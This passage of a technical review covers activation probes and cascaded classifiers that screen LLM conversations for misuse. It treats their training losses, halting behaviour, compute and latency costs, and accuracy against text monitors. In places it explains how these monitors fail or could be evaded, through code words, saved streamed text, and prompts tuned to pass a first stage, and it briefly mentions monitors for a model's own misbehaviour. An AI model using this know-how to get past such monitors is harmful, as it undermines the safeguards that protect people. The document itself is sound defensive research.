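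The effect is easiest to see in an answer with only three averaged scores, −3, −3 and +2. With τ = 1, the third position receives about 98.7% of the weight. The resulting penalty depends on the answer's label:

| Label of the answer | Loss with equal weights | Loss with the new weights |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful | 2.07 | 0.17 |
| Harmless | 0.74 | 2.10 |

If the answer is harmful, the probe was right to give the opening a low score and the later passage a high one. Equal weighting would still penalize the low opening score heavily, but the new weighting barely does. If the answer is harmless, the high score at the end is a false alarm that would have cut off the user's answer. The new weighting nearly triples the penalty for this mistake.

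The probe is still penalized if it gives every position in a harmful answer a low score. If all three scores were −3, each position would get a third of the weight and the loss would be 3.05, so training would push the scores up.

The weighting also has to favour high scores specifically. If it favoured confident scores, meaning those far from zero in either direction, it would give a lot of weight to −3 too, and would again penalise the probe for correctly treating the opening of a harmful answer as harmless.

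Cunningham, Wei and colleagues tested averaging and weighting, separately and together, on their collection of jailbreak attempts. They set every probe to flag the same share of ordinary conversations. The probe with neither change let the most attacks through, either change alone reduced the number, and both together reduced it most. The combination also did better than training on the highest score so far, a method from the original Constitutional Classifiers. That method resembles actual use, where one high score is enough to stop an answer, but each training step uses only the highest-scoring position.

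He, Sel and colleagues (2026) argue in *Segment-Level Coherence for Robust Harmful Intent Probing in LLMs* that the weighted loss still lets a few high-scoring passages determine the verdict. A few technical terms in a legitimate conversation between biologists can cause a false alarm, even when the training data contains many harmless scientific exchanges.

The remedy bases the training verdict on the average of the eight highest-scoring windows. A second penalty, applied only to harmless exchanges, discourages isolated peaks among the suspicious windows. Applying it to harmful exchanges as well tended to make the probe worse, probably because real evidence of harm can appear in several separate places, such as a request and a later elaboration.

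In tests reported by He and colleagues, with 1% of harmless exchanges flagged, their probe increased the share of harmful exchanges caught by 35.55% over strong streaming probes. The gains on chemical weapons were smaller. On a version of AUC that emphasises low false positive rates, their probe scored 81.7% on Llama-3.1-8B, compared with 78.9% for the method of Cunningham, Wei and colleagues. The Llama result varied between runs by nearly as much as this difference, but the improvement also appeared on Qwen3 and Gemma 2.

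A single token, if extreme enough, can satisfy the requirement of eight high windows, because neighbouring windows share 15 of their 16 tokens. The extra penalty may discourage this in harmless exchanges, but He and colleagues acknowledge that performance still declines in long professional conversations full of specialist terms.

### The running average in use

When the probe runs on live traffic, Cunningham, Wei and colleagues replace the 16-token window with a running average, so the system stores one number per conversation instead of the latest 16 scores. They did not try the running average in training because the window already worked well there.

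An example with convenient numbers shows how it behaves. Let the average start at 0, give each new score a weight of 0.5, as in the 2025 probes, and halt the answer when the average exceeds 2:

| Token | Raw score | Running average | Halt? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −2 | −1 | No |
| 2 | −1 | −1 | No |
| 3 | 3 | 1 | No |
| 4 | 3 | 2 | No |
| 5 | 3 | 2.5 | Yes |

The third token's score is above the threshold, but the average rises only to 1. If the fourth score had been −2, the average would have fallen to −0.5 and the spike would have had no further effect. But the high scores continue, so the average reaches the threshold at the fourth token and passes it at the fifth.

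The weight determines how quickly the system reacts. He and colleagues use a weight of 0.1, which makes the average much steadier. If the average starts at 0, a run of 3s would take eleven tokens to push it above 2, compared with two tokens at a weight of 0.5. Eleven tokens are enough to give someone a quantity, a temperature or the name of a chemical. A steadier average therefore reduces false alarms but may let short pieces of harmful information through.

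A probe can also keep several averages at once. One version of PGuard tracks averages with short and long memories and learns how to combine them with the activations at the current token. Another learns when to update its memory. Both detected harmful responses better than a simpler version that scored each position separately. PGuard can save computation by calculating a score only once every few tokens. The versions with memory still update it at every token, so the next score takes the skipped text into account.

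### What happens after a halt

Once the score passes the threshold, the surrounding software determines what the user sees. AI companies document several possible outcomes for their safety classifiers, but usually do not specify whether a probe or a text classifier triggered a given halt.

The safest option is to withhold the answer until the checks are complete. OpenAI's *Streaming vs Blocking* describes this as the default in the company's Guardrails software for developers. Streaming the answer instead makes it appear sooner but can expose the user to unsafe text.

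A company can also hold back text from only some users. According to OpenAI's *Safety checks*, the company may delay streaming for someone who is potentially violating its policies while it runs additional checks. Streaming begins only if the response passes. Most users therefore receive their answers without this delay. OpenAI's *Additional safety checks for biological and cybersecurity requests* tells users that a notice about such a check does not by itself mean they have broken the rules.

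Once text has started reaching the user, the system can only cut it off. According to Anthropic's *Handle streaming refusals*, a guide for developers who build products on Claude, a response cut off this way ends with a marker that gives "refusal" as the reason for stopping. The developer has to write any message the user sees, and must remove or rephrase the turn that triggered the refusal before continuing, or Claude's classifiers will keep refusing. The response still has a success status, so software that checks only for errors won't detect the refusal.

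Anthropic's *Refusals and fallback* instructs developers to discard any partial output. This keeps an unfinished answer from being mistaken for a complete one, but a user may already have read the text on the screen, and an attacker who connects directly to the model can save it as it arrives.

Some systems replace the answer with a standard refusal. *Defending Large Language Models Against Jailbreak Attacks via In-Decoding Safety-Awareness Probing* (2026) does this. It leaves gentler responses to future work, such as removing only the harmful part or guiding the model towards a safe continuation.

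Anthropic offers a different kind of replacement, in which another Claude model takes over the request. If the halt comes partway through a streamed answer, the second model receives the partial text and continues from there. Without streaming, it starts again and does not see the partial text. Depending on the type of risk, the replacement may be a less capable model. This makes a false alarm less disruptive for a harmless user and limits the help a harmful user can get. Some kinds of request have no recommended replacement, so the refusal stands.

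Halting is more complicated when the model works as an agent, because it may have run a program, changed a file or sent a message several steps before the probe's score passes the threshold. Under Anthropic's instructions for switching models, developers should delete the first model's pending requests to tools that run in their own software when a second model takes over. They should keep calls to tools on Anthropic's servers only if these have already returned a result. This gives the second model a consistent record, but deleting a request does not undo anything a tool has already done.

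Stopping an agent can also damage legitimate work. OpenAI warns that the safeguards on its Astra model may slow, pause or stop harmless tasks, including long-running agent tasks. A separate monitor, which looks for misbehaviour by the model itself, can pause a task in ChatGPT or in OpenAI's programming agent, Codex, and ask the user to review the next action. When the model is used through the API, the task stops instead.

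With agents, a convenient time to intervene is before a tool request runs. Software normally needs the complete request before it can carry it out, and nobody needs to read the request as the model writes it. A system could therefore hold each request until the probe has scored all of it, even if it streams the rest of the answer. This would prevent a flagged action from running, but it would still miss a harmful plan whose individual steps all look ordinary.

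## How much computation and delay does screening add?

Screening can add computation, expense, and delay, and a design that adds little of one may add a lot of another. A text classifier as large as the guarded model roughly doubles the computation, but the user may notice no delay if the classifier runs on separate machines while the answer streams. A probe does very little arithmetic, but inefficient software for reading the activations can make the guarded model several times slower.

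### Counting operations

A linear probe performs one multiplication and one addition for every number it reads. If a model has L layers and represents each token with d numbers per layer, a probe that reads every layer needs about 2 × L × d operations per token. Cunningham, Wei and colleagues work this out for Gemma 3 27B, an open Google model with 27 billion parameters:

2 × 46 × 4,096 ≈ 377,000 operations per token

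A text classifier has to run its own forward pass, which takes about two operations per parameter for each token. For Gemma 3 4B, a small model with 4 billion parameters, that is about 8 billion operations per token, or 21,000 times as many as the probe uses.

This estimate uses the wrong layer count and width for Gemma 3 27B, which has 62 layers and represents each token with 5,376 numbers. With the correct values, the probe needs about 667,000 operations per token. The text classifier still needs 12,000 times as many, so the conclusion holds. Gemma itself needs about 54 billion operations per token, so the probe adds roughly 0.001% to the computation and the text classifier about 15%.

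More elaborate probes also need little computation. A probe with 12.6 million parameters, like the ones in *Safety Beyond the Interface*, would need about 25 million operations per token if it ran on every token, which is still about 300 times fewer than the text classifier. Kramár and colleagues point out that attention probes can update their score after each token without recalculating over the whole exchange, even though every new token changes the weights of all the earlier ones. The combined score is one sum divided by another, so the software can keep both sums and add one term to each as a token arrives.

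The operation count for the text classifier omits the part of attention that grows with the length of the conversation. The count for the probe omits the work of moving activations to wherever the probe runs, which matters more than the arithmetic.

### Using the expensive classifier rarely

A text classifier costs much less if it reads only a small share of the traffic. In a cascade, a cheap first stage scores every exchange and decides which ones need the second stage. Kramár and colleagues use two thresholds:

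- If the probe's score is at or below the lower threshold, the exchange passes.
- If the score is at or above the upper threshold, the system blocks the exchange.
- If the score falls in between, the system escalates the exchange to a language model, which decides.

In some systems, the probe can't block an exchange by itself and can only escalate it for further checking. The production system that Cunningham, Wei and colleagues built works this way. When the probe's score passes a single threshold, the exchange goes to a text classifier based on Claude Haiku 4.5, a small Anthropic model. The final raw score is 0.55 times the probe's score plus 0.45 times the classifier's. If the probe gives +3 and the classifier −5, the result is −0.6, so the classifier's score outweighs a fairly confident score from the probe. Averaging the two helps partly because they tend to make different mistakes.

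An upper threshold saves little money, since very few exchanges are obviously harmful. It mainly saves time, because the system can block an exchange without waiting for a second check. But this means nothing checks the probe's most confident false alarms.

A developer can also start from a fixed budget. *Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes* (2025) describes a method that sends a chosen percentage of cases, those where the probe is least certain, to a language model and averages the two predictions. The combination did better than either monitor alone across a range of budgets. The method treats scores near the median as uncertain, which makes sense for a test set with many positive examples. In real traffic the median exchange is plainly harmless, so a developer screening for misuse would have to centre the uncertain range elsewhere.

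Whatever the rule, the average cost of a cascade is:

cost per exchange = cost of first stage + escalation rate × cost of second stage

Cunningham, Wei and colleagues built two cascades that illustrate the formula. The first stage of the earlier one was a text classifier about a third as expensive as the second stage, and it escalated about 10% of traffic. The later one used a probe, which escalated about 5.5%. If the second stage costs 1, the totals are:

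| First stage | Cost of first stage | Escalation rate | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (second stage reads everything) | 0 | 100% | 1 |
| Text classifier | 0.33 | 10% | 0.43 |
| Probe | almost 0 | 5.5% | 0.055 |

Dividing 0.43 by 0.055 gives 7.8, which matches the eightfold reduction in computation that the researchers report for replacing the first text classifier with a probe. By the same formula, the first stage used 77% of the computation in the earlier cascade, because even a small language model uses a lot of computation when it has to read everything.

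The researchers compared the computation each system used with that of Anthropic's previous generation of classifiers, which they set at 100. A single exchange classifier used 150, because a larger model now had to read the answers. The cascade of two text classifiers used 27.8, and the cascade with a probe used 3.5. Part of the reduction came from an updated second-stage classifier with a more efficient serving pipeline, which had already cut computation to a third.

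The original Constitutional Classifiers added 23.7% to the computation needed to run the model. If the previous generation in this comparison added about as much, a system with a relative compute of 3.5 would add about 0.8%. This conversion is rough because the systems guarded different models.

When the first stage uses almost no computation, the total depends almost entirely on the escalation rate. If a burst of unusual traffic raised that rate from 5.5% to 20%, the probe cascade would need almost four times as much computation. The same rise of 14.5 percentage points would increase the text cascade's computation by only a third. The total also depends on conversation length, because the second stage has to process the whole exchange. If long conversations are more likely to cross the threshold, escalated conversations will account for more than 5.5% of the tokens, and the formula will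 underestimate the computation needed.

The threshold therefore determines how much computation screening uses. On the researchers' collection of jailbreak attempts, a similar cascade resisted attacks better than the text classifier alone with a hundredth of the computation, which corresponds to sending only about 1% of the work to the text classifier. In the month-long trial on real traffic, the researchers sent it more than five times that share.

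### The Gemini cascade

Kramár and colleagues tested the two-threshold rule on cyberattack requests, with Gemini 2.5 Flash as the second stage. They measured test error as a weighted mix of false positives and false negatives. Their chosen probe alone had a test error of 2.64% and used less than a ten-thousandth of the computation the language models needed. Flash alone had a test error of 2.04%. Combining the probe and Flash gave a lower error than Flash alone, with roughly one fiftieth of the computation.

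The saving is much better established than the gain in accuracy. The error bars are wide and most overlap, so the cascade may be no more accurate than Flash. The researchers also found the best cascades by trying many thresholds on the test data, which tends to make the best one look better than it is. They consider this a minor problem because they varied only one parameter.

The study also reports that escalating 8% of prompts gave a lower error than the probe or the language model alone. By the simple formula, escalating 8% should cost about a twelfth as much as Flash, not a fiftieth. The two figures may refer to different thresholds, or the escalated prompts may have been shorter than average. Some test prompts contained more than 900,000 tokens, so a few long ones could change the cost considerably.

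Past a certain point, escalating more prompts to Flash made the cascade worse, presumably because Flash was then replacing verdicts that the probe had got right. Flash also gave better results as the second stage than the larger, more expensive Gemini 2.5 Pro at every level of spending, even though the researchers did not count the cost of Pro's reasoning before each verdict.

### From operations to dollars

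In October 2026, Goodfire, a company that develops tools for interpreting AI models, published prices for screening Kimi K3. It put the cost of probes at about $185 per million exchanges, compared with $5,420 for one text monitor and about $200,000 for another.

These figures come from the company that sells the technology. The comparison is fair only if the monitors catch similar amounts of misuse with similar numbers of false alarms. Still, the pattern is plausible. The cheaper text monitor costs 29 times as much as the probes, a far smaller ratio than the 12,000 in the operation count for Gemma. Part of the reason is probably that the cost of a running service also includes memory, data transfer and software overhead, which probes reduce much less than they reduce the arithmetic.

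A probe loses some of its advantage when a developer can't read the guarded model's activations, for example because another company hosts the model. The developer can instead run the text through a second, open model and probe that one. Goodfire did this for Rakuten, a Japanese internet company that wanted to detect personal data in text. Goodfire reports that the system cost 10 to 500 times less than common setups in which a language model judges the text. The second model still has to read every exchange, and running it accounts for most of the computation in this design.

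### Delay before and during the answer

Screening adds the most noticeable delay when a text classifier must approve the request before the guarded model starts. *A BERTology View of LLM Orchestrations* (2026) compared this arrangement with probes inside Llama-3.2-3B, a small open model. The simplest probes added very little delay compared with running the model without screening. The model and its probe used 6.5 to 7.0 gigabytes of memory, while the model and a separate classifier used 8.0 to 22.8.

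The comparison somewhat favors probes, because the two largest text classifiers had more than twice as many parameters as the model they guarded. A company with a very large model would normally use a classifier much smaller than that model. It could also let the model start generating text while the classifier processes the request, and hold back the text until the classifier finishes.

Delays during the answer are more of a problem for probes, because they share hardware with the guarded model. Yu, Xiong and colleagues (2026), in *Enabling Performant and Flexible Model-Internal Observability for LLM Inference*, measured how much copying activations out of a running model slows it down. With Llama-3.1-8B, their software raised the time per token from 7.0 to 7.3 milliseconds. Conventional methods that made the model wait for each copy made each token take five to eight times as long. Both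 approaches collect the same kind of data, so nearly all of the difference comes from how the software moves it.

*GateWatch* (Spanioli and David, 2026) avoids most of this movement by choosing in advance a few facts about the activations to keep. Each probe combines yes-or-no features with simple logic, such as "the first feature or the second, but not the third". An average probe uses about four features. The server calculates only those features and stores a few bits for each conversation, such as whether a feature has been active at any token so far.

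Running 1,000 of these probes at once reduced Gemma-2-9B's throughput (the number of tokens it can produce per second across all users) by 2% to 3%. It also reduced the space for the key-value cache, which holds attention information about earlier tokens, by 0.2%. With a smaller cache, the model can handle fewer or shorter conversations at once. Temporarily storing the activations of all 42 layers, without running any probes, reduced throughput by 7.2% and cache space by 6.2%.

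The probes averaged only about 80% accuracy across 24 classification tasks, so a company could not safely use them to block customers. But the test gives a realistic idea of the overhead of running many monitors at once. A company that loses 2% to 3% of throughput needs to buy 2% to 3% more hardware to handle the same traffic.

Goodfire reports that running four probes on Kimi K3 added less than 2% delay. *Kimi K3 Reveals How a Giant Frontier AI Model Works* gives a speed of 62 tokens per second, so a 500-token answer takes about 8 seconds. A 2% delay would add 0.16 seconds spread over the whole answer, which few readers would notice.

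### Waiting for the second stage

A cascade adds a different kind of delay. When a probe escalates an exchange midway through an answer, the second stage takes time to classify it, while the guarded model can keep generating text. The number of tokens generated during the wait is the model's generation speed multiplied by the waiting time.

The table below uses speeds of 62 tokens per second for Kimi K3 and 143 for Llama-3.1-8B, the latter calculated from its 7.0 milliseconds per token. The waiting times are assumptions. A small classifier might take 0.2 seconds if it has already processed most of the conversation and 0.5 seconds if it has to process the conversation first. A language model that reasons in writing before it answers might take 3 seconds.

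| Time for the verdict | Tokens from Kimi K3 | Tokens from Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 seconds | 12 | 29 |
| 0.5 seconds | 31 | 71 |
| 3 seconds | 186 | 429 |

Thirty-one tokens are roughly two dozen words, and the 186 tokens that Kimi K3 generates in 3 seconds could contain several steps of a procedure.

The developer has to choose whether to stream or hold the text that the guarded model writes before the verdict. Streaming it avoids interrupting harmless users, but a harmful user receives all of it. If the system holds the text, the guarded model keeps writing, and after the verdict the system releases the held text all at once or discards it.

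Holding the stream adds an average of less than 0.03 seconds per exchange, with an escalation rate of 5.5% and a verdict after half a second. Nearly 95% of exchanges have no delay, and the rest are delayed by half a second. Users may not notice a pause in the middle of an answer. People read about four words per second, while Kimi K3 generates more than forty, so after a few seconds there is plenty of unread text on the screen. A pause at the beginning is more obvious because there is nothing to read yet.

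An attacker can save streamed text and read it later, so letting the stream run during a check is risky even if the user won't have read the last few sentences when the halt comes. For subjects where a few sentences could do serious damage, holding the output of escalated exchanges until the check finishes is probably worth the occasional pause. A verdict that takes several seconds is harder to justify, particularly in a voice assistant, where the user hears the silence.

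Exchanges that stay close to the threshold can add more delay, because the system may escalate the same answer several times. Cunningham, Wei and colleagues use prompt caching to reduce the computation needed for repeated checks. Their exchange classifier stores its work on the earlier text and evaluates new tokens in batches, so it doesn't have to reprocess the conversation from the start each time.

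### Getting at the activations

All these estimates assume that a developer can read a model's activations while it serves users, which standard software makes difficult. vLLM is a popular open-source program for running language models efficiently. *vLLM Hook v1* (2026) reports that the standard package does not support reading or changing important internal states, and presents a plug-in that does.

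The difficulty comes from the methods that make these programs fast. Yu and colleagues explain that the programs prepare a fixed sequence of operations for the graphics processor (GPU) and replay it for each token, involving the main processor as little as possible. The programs also overwrite memory as soon as the model no longer needs the contents. The usual way to inspect a model is to insert a small Python function that runs when a layer finishes, but this interrupts the replay and forces the program to use a slower method of execution.

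Their alternative adds the copying step to the prepared sequence. The GPU copies the chosen activations into a reserved area of its own memory, then continues running the model while a separate process moves the copies elsewhere. Adding this step left the model's output bit-for-bit identical in most positions, but in a few it changed the output slightly by preventing the software from merging neighbouring operations.

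The connection between the GPU and the rest of the computer also limits how much data a screen can export. At two bytes per number, Kimi K3's 670,000 or so activations per token take up 1.3 megabytes, which comes to 83 megabytes per second for one conversation. A thousand simultaneous conversations would produce 83 gigabytes per second. When the connection can't keep up, Yu and colleagues' system can either slow the model down or stop observing some requests. Skipping requests is reasonable for research, but in a misuse screen it would let some exchanges through unchecked. A safer design runs the probe on the GPU and exports only its score.

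When several requests begin with the same long text, a serving system can cache its work on that text and reuse it. The cache keeps the attention information but usually not the activations that a probe reads. A probe that scores every token would therefore miss the reused part, unless the system has saved the old scores or processes the text again. A probe that reads only the last token avoids this problem, because the model always computes that token anew.

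### Storing activations and retraining the probe

Training a probe requires far more storage than running one. Suppose a developer has 100,000 labelled exchanges of 500 tokens each. Saving the activations from one layer of Kimi K3 would take about 720 gigabytes, and saving them from all 93 layers would take 67 terabytes. Keeping only the last token of each exchange would reduce this to 1.4 gigabytes per layer, but the developer could not then train probes that read the other tokens.

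Long prompts make the problem worse. At Kimi K3's width, one layer's activations for a single million-token prompt take up about 14 gigabytes. Kramár and colleagues could not fit the activations from their long prompts in their accelerators' memory, even on a large cluster. They had to keep moving data in and out during training, which made training 22 times as expensive as it was on short prompts. This was one reason they designed probes that could learn from short prompts and still work on long ones.

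Collecting the activations also takes engineering work. Goodfire's *Interpretability Infrastructure at Frontier Scale* describes doing this for a trillion-parameter model, where the company could not simply attach a hook and save the results because of the optimisations used in serving.

A developer has to repeat part of this work for every new version of the guarded model. Cunningham, Wei and colleagues developed their probe on Claude Sonnet 4, but the production system needed one for Claude Sonnet 4.5. A text classifier is easier to reuse because it takes only text as input, although a new model may write in ways that require new thresholds.

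The computing cost of an update can be small. Running the 50 million tokens in the example above through a new model would cost $150 at an assumed price of $3 per million tokens, and fitting a small classifier adds little to that. Testing is likely to cost much more, because the developer has to reset the thresholds, check how the new probe works with the second stage, and find out whether attackers can get past it. People spent an estimated 1,736 hours attacking the production system of Cunningham, Wei and colleagues. Repeating that effort at an assumed $50 an hour would cost about $87,000.

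Companies with a lot of traffic can recover these fixed costs more easily. By Goodfire's figures, probes save about $5,200 per million exchanges compared with the cheaper text monitor. If building and testing a probe costs $100,000 per model version, it pays for itself after about 19 million exchanges. A large chatbot could reach that number quickly, but a small service that changes models every few months might spend less on a text classifier.

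## Do internal states reveal misuse better than the text does?

A probe needs little compute, which is reason enough to use it as a first filter. Whether it can also classify an exchange as well as a text classifier depends on how much of the user's purpose the activations reflect, and how much of that information such a small classifier can extract.

### The case for activations

The main argument for reading activations is that they can reveal misuse that the text disguises. If an attacker tells a model to call a chemical reagent "vanilla" throughout its answer, the text may look harmless. But for the model to give correct quantities and temperatures, its activations must encode which reagent "vanilla" stands for. Anthropic similarly argues that Claude's internal representations, which the company compares to "gut intuitions", are much harder for an attacker to manipulate than its final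 output.

A text classifier as capable as the guarded model could decode "vanilla" too, since the guarded model computes its activations from the same text. But developers usually use much smaller text classifiers to save money, and a small model may not follow a riddle or cipher that the guarded model handles easily. Activations should therefore help most when the guarded model is far more capable than the text classifier.

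The argument has a gap because a model can represent a reagent without representing that the user wants a weapon, and the probe needs evidence of that intent. The model may also represent the harmful subject only after it has begun to answer, as happened with the "Babies Outlive Mustard Block" prompt.

An AI agent's series of tool requests can be unsafe even when no single message is harmful. *Agent Safety From Within* (2026) reports that this kind of risk does not show up in the outputs of guard models, which are text classifiers built to judge safety, but does show up in internal states. The activation pattern for this risk was almost unrelated to the one for harmful content, so a probe trained only on harmful messages would probably miss it.

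### The case for text

A text classifier with billions of parameters has far more capacity than a linear probe, which can only add up what the guarded model has already computed. The classifier can take further steps, such as comparing a request with a detailed policy. *The Bitter Lesson of Misuse Detection* argues that detecting misuse is itself a capability, so more powerful models should be able to notice subtler problems. Kramár and colleagues also consider language models inherently more robust to unfamiliar inputs because they are more general.

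The extra information in a model's internal states should matter most when a harmful request and a legitimate one concern the same material. *The Entanglement Wall* (2026) tested probes on 70 harmful requests and 70 harmless ones on matching topics. At a threshold chosen on broader data, a probe on a Llama model blocked 69 of the 70 harmless requests.

Moving the threshold may not solve this. Suppose the harmful and harmless requests in a pair on one topic score 7 and 5, and those in a pair on another topic score 4 and 2. The harmful request scores higher in both pairs, but any threshold low enough to catch the harmful request that scores 4 will also block the harmless one that scores 5. The probe detects a difference within each topic, but the topic affects the score more.

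A text classifier is also easier to maintain, since a developer can update it separately and reuse it on any model, but a probe may not have to be refitted for every new version of a model. Tsatsos (2026), in *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation*, trained probes on four open base models and applied them unchanged to a later chat version and a later reasoning version of each, the latter trained on another model's output. On the prompts in the main test, the AUC changed by between −1.1 and +2.7 percentage points. AUC measures only how well a probe ranks prompts, so the old threshold may no longer work, and an unrelated new model would still need its own probe.

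### Do probes read more than keywords?

If a probe only detects alarming words, a word counter could replace it. Tsatsos tested this by comparing probes with text classifiers that gave each word, or each short sequence of characters, a fixed weight. The prompts came from XSTest, a collection of 250 safe and 200 unsafe prompts that share the same alarming vocabulary. For example, "How can I kill a Python process?" is safe, while "How can I kill a person?" is unsafe. Every test used types of prompt that were absent from training.

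The probes' AUC was 15 to 20 percentage points higher than that of the best of these text classifiers. Tsatsos then trained both kinds of classifier on all of XSTest and tested them on 2,474 prompts from other sources. The probes' advantage shrank to between 3 and 20 points, depending on the model. The probes also flagged 29% to 42% of a set of benign prompts that sound harmful. Tsatsos concludes that the probes respond partly to how harmful a prompt appears.

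*False Sense of Security* (2025) reached a more negative conclusion. Its probes were more than 98% accurate on familiar data but much less accurate on unfamiliar data, which suggested that they had learned superficial patterns. According to Tsatsos's summary, the probes relied on trigger words and the phrasing of instructions, and simple classifiers based on word counts performed just as well.

*Regime-Conditional Verification* (2026) made a similar comparison for a different task, predicting when a safety classifier had made a mistake. Probes on the classifier's internal states caught 29% to 81% of the unsafe items that the classifier had missed, while features based on the wording caught 7% to 56%. The probes' rate was higher by more than 21 points in all six combinations of classifier and dataset.

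Probes evidently detect more than keywords, but how much more depends on the training data and the test. A word counter is also a weak baseline because it cannot interpret a riddle or identify who is asking for what, while a language model trained to detect misuse can do both.

### Probes against trained text classifiers

In a 2025 study, Cunningham, Peng and colleagues compared probes of a model's internal states with text classifiers. They trained both on about 70,000 synthetic prompts, half of which were attempts to obtain information about biological weapons. The text classifiers ranged from one the size of the guarded model to one that needed only 0.6% of that model's computation.

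The harmful half of the test contained about 4,000 dangerous questions in various disguises, some of them new to the classifiers. It also contained 2,500 inputs that had drawn harmful responses when people attacked other Claude models. The researchers compared how many attacks each classifier caught at false positive rates between 0.1% and 10%.

The two better linear probes performed between the text classifiers that needed 2% and 9% of the guarded model's computation. One used a moving average of token scores, and the other read the end of an added question about biological weapons. A probe that averaged over the whole input did worse than the smallest text classifier.

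The study also tested partial retraining, a compromise between a probe and a separate classifier. The guarded model runs as usual until just before its last layer. The original last layer then writes the answer, while a retrained copy of that layer processes the same activations, together with those for an added question, and predicts "harmful" or "not". Because the original layer stays unchanged, the retraining cannot affect the model's answers.

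Retraining this one layer worked about as well as a separate classifier that uses 25% as much computation as the guarded model, and not much worse than a full-size one. Retraining 2, 4, 8 or 16 layers did not clearly improve the results. The extra layer and the added question use more computation than a linear probe, but much less than a separate classifier of similar quality.

One result suggests that using a large model's activations improves detection as well as reducing computation. The partially retrained classifiers fitted their training data considerably worse than fully trained ones that did equally well on the test. Their training errors were similar to those of much smaller classifiers. The researchers think that building on a larger model helped the partially retrained classifiers handle unfamiliar examples.

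All these classifiers saw only the user's input. In 2026, Cunningham, Wei and colleagues compared a probe on Claude Sonnet 4 with two text classifiers, and all three could follow the whole exchange. One text classifier was built from Claude Haiku 4.5, and the other from an internal Anthropic model about a third of its size. They used the same roughly 7,000 attempts to extract CBRN information as in their test of layers, and set every classifier to flag 0.1% of WildChat conversations.

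Although the probe is only a weighted sum, it stopped more attacks than the smaller text classifier and almost as many as the one built from Haiku. But it also flagged more of the harmless scientific requests that a chemist or biologist might make, even though the classifiers were set to refuse ordinary chat at the same rate.

The comparison also has limits as a test of activations against text:

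- The probe used the activations of a larger model than either text classifier. The results do not show whether it would match a text classifier built from Sonnet 4 itself. In fact, a classifier of that kind supplied the scores from which the probe learned.
- The attacks were a fixed collection. The earlier systems in the study all relied on text classifiers, so if attackers developed many of these prompts against them, the test would favour the probe.

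Google DeepMind's results on cyberattack requests point to the same conclusion. Kramár and colleagues' best probes performed about as well as Gemini 2.5 Flash and the larger Gemini 2.5 Pro, and better than the smaller Flash Lite. However, the probes were trained on labelled examples of the task, while the language models were given only a written instruction. Trying eight other instructions did not significantly improve the language models' performance. Training one of the language models on the same examples might have, and would have made the comparison fairer.

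### Why a combination does best

Cunningham, Wei and colleagues got their best result by averaging the raw scores of the probe and the Haiku-based classifier, which together missed substantially fewer attacks than either did alone. Combining the two text classifiers helped only modestly, although it took more compute.

Averaging two classifiers helps most when they make different mistakes. Imagine that a classifier's raw score is the sum of a correct signal and a random error. The signal is 5 points higher for harmful exchanges than for harmless ones. The errors follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1. If two such classifiers have errors with a correlation of ρ, averaging their scores leaves the signal unchanged and reduces the standard deviation of the error to

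√((1 + ρ) / 2)

The developer can then lower the threshold without flagging more harmless exchanges. With the false positive rate fixed at 0.1%, the results are:

| Classifier | Standard deviation of the error | Attacks missed |
|---|---|---|
| One alone | 1.00 | 2.8% |
| Average of two, correlation 0.9 | 0.97 | 2.1% |
| Average of two, correlation 0.5 | 0.87 | 0.4% |

In this example, adding a second classifier removes most of the misses if its mistakes differ moderately from the first's, but barely helps if they are nearly the same.

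The researchers used rank correlation to measure how closely two classifiers agree on the order of the exchanges from least to most suspicious. This correlation was lower between the probe and the Haiku-based classifier than between the two text classifiers, even though all three had learned from similar data. The researchers infer that the probe uses signals that the text classifiers miss.

That explanation is plausible, but the experiment does not rule out others. The probe was more accurate than the smaller text classifier, so pairing with it would have worked better even if the correlation had been the same. The probe also read a different, larger model, which may account for some of the disagreement. A text classifier built from a different family of models might also make usefully different errors.

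The researchers chose the weights for each pair using the same exchanges they used to report results, which makes every combination look slightly better than it is. This probably matters little for the probe and the Haiku-based classifier, because equal weights were nearly the best. The production system's weights, 0.55 for the probe and 0.45 for the classifier, are almost equal too.

Combining classifiers that make different errors can help even when the system does not average their scores. In the 2025 study, a low-compute first stage followed by the full-size classifier sometimes did slightly better than the full-size classifier alone. Cunningham, Peng and colleagues think the first stage filtered out harmless prompts that the larger classifier would have flagged by mistake. They warn that the benefit could disappear against real attackers, who only need to find prompts that the first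 stage classifies as safe.

### High-stakes conversations

The studies by Anthropic and Google used internal models and data. *Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes*, by McKenzie, Pawar and colleagues, offers a more open comparison on a related task: identifying conversations in which a model's actions or answers could have serious real-world consequences. These include some misuse, but also conversations with patients who need medical advice.

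The researchers had GPT-4o write the training data. The first examples relied too heavily on particular words to convey high or low stakes, so the researchers had GPT-4o first invent varied situations, then write requests for each in different tones, lengths and languages. They also removed examples that a classifier based on word counts could label too easily.

The test data came from six existing collections, five of them natural. They included conversations with assistants, medical records and attempts to provoke harmful answers. GPT-4o labelled these as well, so a classifier could do well partly by learning what GPT-4o tends to label as high-stakes. The researchers checked some of the labels by hand and mostly agreed with them.

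The probes read one layer of Llama-3.3-70B, an open model with 70 billion parameters. McKenzie and colleagues compared them with two kinds of text monitor. For the fine-tuned monitors, they trained entire language models on the same synthetic data. For the prompted monitors, they gave a language model the conversation with two possible assessments, high-stakes and low-stakes, and measured which one the model assigned a higher probability.

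The best probes reached an average AUC above 91%. They did better than text monitors with 1 billion parameters and some with 8 to 12 billion, but worse than the fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B and the prompted models with 27 and 70 billion. The gap was clearer when only 1% of low-stakes conversations were flagged. At that threshold, the best probe caught 43% of the high-stakes conversations and the best text monitor caught 55%. The researchers consider neither good enough to interrupt users on its own.

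The probes improved considerably with real examples from the test collections. Adding 32 helped, and with enough examples the probes outperformed even the prompted 70-billion-parameter model. The researchers did not give the fine-tuned text monitors the same examples, so the study does not show which approach would perform better if both had them.

The probe made several kinds of errors on hand-written tests. It classified a question about collecting a food delivery through "emergency exit doors" as high-stakes, but not when the researchers removed the word "emergency". Jokes sometimes lowered the scores of serious requests, and the phrase "responsible money laundering" could mislead the probe. Putting a request for ways to harass people after a request for a holiday itinerary also lowered the score. At least some of these errors seem to come from the keyword problem that the researchers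 had tried to remove from the training data.

Still, combining the probe with a text monitor helped even when the monitor was weaker than the probe. This result, from a different model and task, supports Anthropic's finding that probes and text monitors make different errors. McKenzie and colleagues leave open whether some dangerous situations can be detected only from activations.

### Asking the model about its own conversation

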